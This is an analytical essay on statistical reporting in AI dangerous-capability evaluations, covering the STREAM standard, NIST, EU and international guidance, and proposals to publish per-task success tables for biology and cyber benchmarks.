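The sample text contains enough information to work out the length of the imaginary test. The best run answered seven more questions correctly than the average run and scored 21.5 percentage points more, so there must be between 31 and 34 questions. Only 32 fits a best score of 68.8%, which is 22 out of 32. For ten runs of 32 questions, the standard error for other questions of the same kind could range from 2.8 points, if attempts at the same question are independent, to 8.8 points, if every attempt at a question has the same result. In the second case, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 65%. In another STREAM sample passage, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. The printed interval is well below 60%, but the wider one includes it.

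The spread in the sample is not purely chance, because the best run, according to the text, used a slightly different, more "academic" prompt. That run accounts for about three quarters of the variance between the ten runs. The other nine average 44.9%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Reporting the unusual prompt as a separate condition, which is the purpose of 4(iii), would be clearer.

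STREAM's sample for 4(iii) repeats the interval from 42.1% to 52.5% but attributes it to five runs instead of ten. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, five runs would give an interval from about 40% to 54%. The same table lists a 5.3-point gain from extra scaffolding (software that helps a model plan or use tools) without an error bar on the gain. Judging by the two printed intervals, the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. These are small mistakes in made-up data, but developers are supposed to copy the format.

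For human performance, the sample has 15 experts, who averaged 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. This interval presumably reflects uncertainty from the choice of experts, since every expert took the full test. Given this interval and the model's, the experts' 14.7-point lead is about 2.5 standard errors. That is fairly good evidence that such experts beat the model on these questions, but neither interval measures how the comparison would change with different questions.

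### An error bar of 0.3 points

Such an error bar can be narrow. SecureBio, which employs two of STREAM's authors, tested a pre-release OpenAI model on the virology questions in VCT, and the model scored 52.0% ± 0.3%. SecureBio's chart of model scores uses at least ten runs per model.

An error of 0.3 points is too small to include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. If the test has the 322 questions that OpenAI describes and the model was run on it ten times, the standard error would be 0.9 points even if all 3,220 answers were independent. The 0.3 must mainly reflect variation between runs.

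This kind of error bar is still useful, because a reader can use it to estimate r, the correlation between attempts at the same task. When a model repeats the same N tasks, the variance of its overall score from run to run is the within-task variance divided by N. So if SD is the standard deviation of the overall score between runs, and p is the average success rate,

r = 1 − N × SD² / (p(1−p))

If the 0.3 is a standard error from ten runs, the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95 points, and r is about 0.88. The 3,220 answers are then equivalent to about 360 independent ones, and the standard error for generalizing to other questions of the same kind is 2.6 points, almost nine times the printed figure. If the 0.3 is instead half the width of a 95% interval, r is about 0.97 and the standard error is only slightly higher, at 2.7 points.

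STREAM could therefore close much of its gap by requiring developers to add a few words saying what their intervals cover. If a developer states that its interval covers repeated runs of the same tasks, a reader who also has the number of tasks and runs can estimate the effective sample size. Like other ways of recovering r, this estimate requires pass-or-fail grading, a constant set-up and unrelated tasks. It is also imprecise when r is low, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

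### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded most tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising the grades, they sent them, with their reasons, to each company's safety team for comment.

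For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight, at least one report met the criterion fully. These figures combine the best reporting from all three companies, so they are higher than the figures for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biological risk questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

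All three companies used a version of VCT. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave, so no report included both of the things readers needed to compare the model with experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other papers to the Gemini results, the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three more. However, the experts had taken a harder version of VCT, so the comparison on that test favours the model.

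The version of VCT used also mattered for o3. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on VCT questions with a single correct option. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. With 322 questions, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent. A confidence interval around each 59% would not have revealed the improvement, because the easier version may no longer have distinguished between the two models. In such cases, criterion 2(ii) requires developers to explain any departure from the test designer's method. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

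None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria. No company gave an example question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated which results would have changed its conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* emphasises the last omission. It objects that OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it had reached that view or what results would change it. An error bar would not answer that objection, because it helps a reader judge whether a score is above or below a threshold only if the developer has set one and explained what follows from crossing it.

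The audit's three authors also helped write STREAM, so the audit is not an independent test of whether the standard works. It covers three reports that predate STREAM. The authors chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Other companies had published too little for a useful comparison, or nothing at all. Reed and colleagues published their reasons for each grade in a spreadsheet with the paper, so others can dispute them.

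Newer reports have some of the same gaps. Anthropic reports its VCT result for Claude Opus 5 without the number of questions or runs, so the result would fail criterion 2(i) and could earn at most half a point for 4(ii). OpenAI's four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra's High threshold would meet 2(i), but they too could earn at most half a point for 4(ii).

### From biology to cybersecurity

McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect it to be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Most of the criteria would need little change, but the statistical ones would need more work. Biology benchmarks often consist of a set of questions that a model answers in full on each run. In cyber tests, the number of attempts can differ between tasks, so a single number of runs would not show which tasks the evaluator tested most.

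STREAM would also need a more precise rule for repeated attempts. It says that a developer who reports the best of N attempts does not have to restate the number of runs, because N implies it. But k does not imply the number of runs behind a pass@k score, because evaluators often estimate the score from more than k attempts at each task, as Chen and colleagues did.

For tests in which the model carries out a long task, criterion 2(i) recommends stating the number of subtasks or another measure of the task's size. This helps readers see how long the task is. But readers could mistake the subtasks, such as the 32 steps of AISI's network attack, for separate tests.

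### Burden and hazard

A list of 28 criteria creates work for safety teams, who often write their reports shortly before a release. A report on six tests could have to meet up to 113 criteria, 18 for each test and five for the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much more effort than a rigorous test already takes, so they consulted AI companies, removed some requirements and wrote a three-page template. When writing the samples, they also found that many criteria took only a few sentences to meet. Developers can state details once if they apply to several tests, and outside testers can fill in the parts they know best.

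This answer is convincing for the statistical criteria. An evaluator already knows how many questions and runs there were, and can calculate a standard error from stored results. Criterion 4(ii) does not require more than one run, since a standard error across questions is an accepted measure of uncertainty. The human data can be harder to get if another organisation collected them. Other parts of STREAM take more effort, such as describing every attempt to get around a model's safeguards. The authors' experience of writing sample answers is limited evidence about how long a real safety team would need.

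The other objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive details and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer then includes a statement from that body, called an attestation, in its report, and graders do not penalise the omission. Redaction alone may be enough for example questions. The sample for that criterion omits the pathogen's name and more than 1,000 words of the model's answer, but still shows what kind of task the model had to do.

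The risk of misuse is a weak reason for leaving out the statistics, because the number of questions, the number of runs and the standard error of an overall score would not help anyone make a weapon. An attestation works best for matters that an expert has to judge from the confidential material, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to get a model's best performance. It works less well for uncertainty, because a reader can't use a statement that the error bars were acceptable. An institute with access to the confidential results could make its attestation more useful by grouping related questions, recalculating the standard error and publishing it.

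The value of an attestation also depends on how free the outside body is to disagree with the developer. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval. An institute that vouches for a developer's unpublished evidence should therefore state whether the developer had the right to edit or withhold its statement.

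## What else has been proposed, and should per-task results be published?

STREAM is voluntary and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Governments and researchers have published other guidance, some of which has legal force in the European Union.

### Other proposals and rules

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the practices are preliminary and adoption is voluntary. NIST had probably not finished a final version by July, because guidance that a network of government institutes issued that month still links to the draft.

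In the draft, NIST separates variation in a score due to chance in the model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items. These correspond to the within-task and between-task variances in Miller's formula. NIST also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Item-level results are per-task outcomes, and the word "consider" makes reporting them optional.

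Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is binding on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act ties to the amount of computing used in training. It requires them to evaluate those models under "standardised protocols ... reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, but this does not make the reports public.

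*Best Practice*, the institutes' July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Reproducing a result requires knowing how many tasks and attempts it involved, so the requirement implicitly covers both numbers. But a reproducible score can still rest on very little evidence, as in case B of the invented suite.

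The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Singapore, whose institute hosts the document. The Network tells outside evaluators to "run multiple trials per item", document how many they ran and how they combined them, use a power analysis to decide how many tasks they need, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It considers summary statistics "insufficient on their own", so it tells evaluators to keep full logs, but it does not ask them to publish the outcomes. The document does not cover tests of AI agents, which include most of the cyber tests described so far, though it says many of the practices apply to agent tests too.

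ISED, the federal department for innovation and science, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* as Canada's contribution to the Network's series of posts. The department wants evaluators to describe their datasets and protocols, disclose conflicts of interest and include confidence intervals in "almost all evaluations".

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to require a "claim inventory" in any paper that asserts a leading model is safe enough. The inventory would list each claim, its scope and the material needed to check it. By default, authors would publish their prompts, code, data (or a substitute for the data) and "instructions sufficient to rerun the claim". If publication is too risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors would inspect the material instead. If that is also impossible, authors could still mention the claim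 but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so it would not cover results that a developer publishes only in a system card.

In the table, a dash means that the provisions described above do not mention the point.

| Document | Binding? | Tasks | Attempts | Per-task outcomes | Uncertainty | Related tasks |
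|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | no | – | a setting to weigh against cost | "consider reporting" them | luck and choice of tasks | – |
| EU AI Act and Code | the Act is; the Code covers signatories | implied by "reproducibility" | implied by "reproducibility" | – | – | – |
| The Network | no | choose by power analysis | several per task, number documented | keep full logs | standard errors or intervals | varied tasks advised |
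| ISED | no | describe the dataset | describe the protocol | – | confidence intervals | – |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | no, a proposal to one conference | release prompts and data | enough detail to rerun | – | from listed causes, such as elicitation | – |

None of these provisions calls for evaluators to say which tasks are related. The Network comes closest by recommending a diverse set of tasks, so that shared quirks are less likely to affect the result.

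ISED is clearer than STREAM about what an interval should cover. It asks for the range of scores to expect on "a different set of similar questions", which is the uncertainty in what NIST calls generalized accuracy. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%, which matches a Wilson interval for 100 independent questions.

ISED adds that a second model with 87 right answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. The caution is justified in this example, since even if the second model got the same 83 questions right plus four more, an exact test on those four would give a p-value of 0.125. But overlap is a poor general rule. If the second model got the same 83 right plus six more, the p-value would be 0.03, although the intervals (74% to 89% and 81% to 94%) would still overlap.

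### Missing thresholds and unreliable agents

AI Lab Watch said companies did not explain in their spring 2025 reports why their results showed safety, and its criticism extends beyond OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but did not say what score would be sufficient. One of its systems, Deep Research, had scored 70% on them. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison.

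A more detailed table of results would help with another of AI Lab Watch's examples, though it would not fix that problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no number, even though the older model had already passed two of the three. Listing successes and attempts for each network would have shown what "generally higher" meant.

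Developers have since dealt with part of the complaint. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a numerical threshold for each of its four main biology tests, but not for its research debugging test.

The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft are concerned instead that evaluators measure how often an AI agent succeeds but not how consistently. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

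NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much the results on each task vary between runs. Readers could then see when two agents with the same accuracy differ in the way that cases A and B do.

For pass-or-fail tasks, this variance can be calculated from the number of successes and attempts, so evaluators would not have to publish anything else. However, five runs provide little information about any single task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts at a task will pass all five runs about 17% of the time, and will then look perfectly reliable. The pattern across many tasks is more informative.

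The comment is mostly about agents that people want to deploy, whose unpredictable failures are a reason not to use them. In a dangerous-capability test, however, low consistency is weak evidence of safety if an attacker can easily retry.

It is hard to know what developers think of these proposals. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on the draft, so any objections from companies may never become public.

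### A table with one row per task

The smallest disclosure that would meet a reader's needs is a table with one row per task. Each row gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and a label shared by related tasks. The tasks have numbers instead of names. Here is an invented example with five tasks.

| Task | Group | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 9 |
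| 3 | B | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | C | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | C | 10 | 0 |

The five success rates are 100%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 0%, so the mean is 50%.

The variance of the five rates is 0.19. Dividing that by the number of tasks gives 0.038, and the square root is the task-level standard error, 19.5 percentage points. Treating the 50 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 7.1 points.

The same steps as for Cybench give a within-task variance of 0.109, a between-task variance of 0.179 and an r of 0.62. The effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.62), or about 7.6.

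These figures don't account for the groups, but a reader who has the group labels can do so with Miller's clustered standard error. The two tasks in group A are above the mean by 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in group C are below it by 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying the deviations within each group gives 0.20 and 0.15. Each pair counts twice, so the sum is 0.70, and dividing by the square of the number of tasks gives 0.028. Adding this to 0.038 gives 0.066, and the square root of that is the clustered standard error, 25.7 points. Dividing the variance of a single attempt, 0.288, by 0.066 gives an effective sample size of 4.4, which is less than the number of tasks.

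Five tasks in three groups are enough to show the arithmetic, but far too few for a real estimate. Even without the adjustment for groups, a 95% interval suited to such a small sample would include every score from 0% to 100%. Readers can easily see this problem from the table, but not from "50% over 50 attempts".

The same four columns also give a pass@2 of 61% and a pass@10 of 80%.

Per-task tables would be more useful if developers kept the same task numbers from one model to the next, so that readers could make paired comparisons. If a developer tested several snapshots or set-ups, each needs its own columns of attempts and successes. Tests with partial credit need the score of every attempt, or at least the average and standard deviation for each task. The table could be a separate data file instead of part of the model report. OpenAI's four biology tests for Astra would need 646 rows,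 which would fit easily in a small file.

US AISI's Cybench results in the 2024 joint report came close to this format, with named tasks and no group labels.

### Leaked questions and dangerous details

Test designers have good reason to keep their questions private, because developers may train later models on public questions, deliberately or not, and the test would then stop measuring anything useful. ISED thinks evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of a test.

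A table of counts does not contain any questions. For example, the data company Scale AI built a test called DualChem with the US government's testing center, CAISI (now CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 chemistry questions, which Scale keeps private, and the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%. Scale could publish 600 numbered rows for each model without revealing a question. The objection therefore rules out none of the columns, only descriptive labels such as the name of a protein or a software flaw.

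A more serious risk is that an attacker could learn from the table which dangerous steps a model can do. In Anthropic's DNA screening test, for example, Claude Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, and if the table named them, an attacker would know which seven to choose. If the rows were numbered at random instead, an attacker would learn only how consistent the model was.

Random numbers give less protection when a reader can work out what a group covers. Suppose a suite has 20 questions on one stage of making a pathogen and five on another, and the test's designers have published those counts. A group of five rows with no successes would reveal where the model fails, and a group of 20 rows full of successes would reveal where it can help. In such a suite, the objection is reason enough to leave out the group column. If there are only a handful of recognisable tasks, it may be reason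 enough to withhold the whole table.

A developer in that position could still publish the number of groups and a clustered standard error, which give readers the most important result of the grouping. It could also replace the rows with the number of tasks the model solved zero times, once, twice and so on. Readers could then still calculate r, but they couldn't make the paired comparison between models.

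The developer could also show the full table to a government institute and publish the institute's attestation, as STREAM allows. ISED similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a developer that refused both publication and confidential review could no longer use the score to claim that its model was below a threshold. This seems fair, because nobody outside the company could check the claim.

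However, in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The joint results for Kimi K3 date from July, so work with the UK institute may be an exception.

### The cost of the table

Producing the counts takes little work, because a short script can turn stored results into rows. An evaluator that follows the Network's advice will already have kept the logs.

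The table does not require repeated attempts, which are more expensive, particularly for long agent tasks. With one attempt per task, the last column contains only zeros and ones. A reader can still calculate the mean, the task-level standard error and the effect of the groups, but not r. A second attempt at each task is enough to estimate r, and if repeating every task costs too much, the evaluator could repeat a random sample.

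The group labels take the most work, because an expert has to decide which tasks depend on the same software, protocol or trick. Each suite needs labelling only once, though, and the labels can be reused for every later model. For tests such as OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which has several questions about each protocol, the groups already exist.

A developer could also abuse the labels by placing every task in its own group, which usually makes the error bar narrower. An outsider who can't see the tasks couldn't challenge the grouping. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. The people who wrote the test could supply the labels before anyone runs a model on it, which would remove most of the temptation if they work for an outside organisation such as SecureBio.

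Cost is therefore a reason to accept one attempt per task in expensive suites, and perhaps to leave the group column empty in a first release, but not to withhold the numbers of attempts and successes from a finished test.

### Are other errors more important?

Sampling error is often not the largest error in a result. A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is how well the testers draw out its abilities with prompts, tools and time. AI Lab Watch reports that when other researchers repeated Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. It also reports that Anthropic measured 0.21 on a set of AI-research tasks for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests, although Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. In the invented suite of 20 tasks, by contrast, the standard error never exceeds about ten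 points.

The tasks may also fail to represent the threat, and a table of exact counts may then make the results look more authoritative than they are.

This objection is correct about the size of the errors, and the table alone cannot show whether a model is safe. All of its columns are still worth publishing, however, because per-task results help readers find some of these other errors. If an older model solves a task nine times in ten and its successor never does, the likely cause is a refusal, a broken tool or a fault in the set-up. If every strong model fails the same question, the answer key may be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors of this kind in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. A fifth column, for attempts that ended in a refusal or a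 technical fault, would make such problems easier to spot.

How testers combine attempts can matter as much as elicitation. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. With the score of every attempt, readers could have calculated both figures themselves.

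Careful elicitation can even increase sampling error, because it can leave fewer tasks for the reported score. Testers who adjust their prompts until a model does well on the test questions will overestimate its ability, so the Network tells evaluators to adjust prompts on one part of a suite and report the score on another. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the tasks for the adjustments and 20–30% for the score, though it says the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. In a suite of 40 tasks, that leaves only eight to 12 for the score, and with ten tasks the standard error is twice as large as with 40. Most dangerous-capability suites are small, so a developer that follows the advice will get a less biased but also less precise estimate of the model's full ability. Readers of its report would need to know how many tasks were used for the score.

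### Who could ask for the table

The EU is best placed to require such a table because it can build on an existing binding duty. The AI Office could treat per-task counts as part of making an evaluation reproducible and request them with each model report. The public would benefit only if the office or the developer published them.

In the US, NIST could replace "consider reporting" with a firmer recommendation and add group labels, but the guidance would still be voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a second draft on 24 November, which is also open for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people with a task ("SI" stands for super intelligence). In these studies, each row of the table would be a participant instead of a task, and the group label would show which participants worked in the same team.
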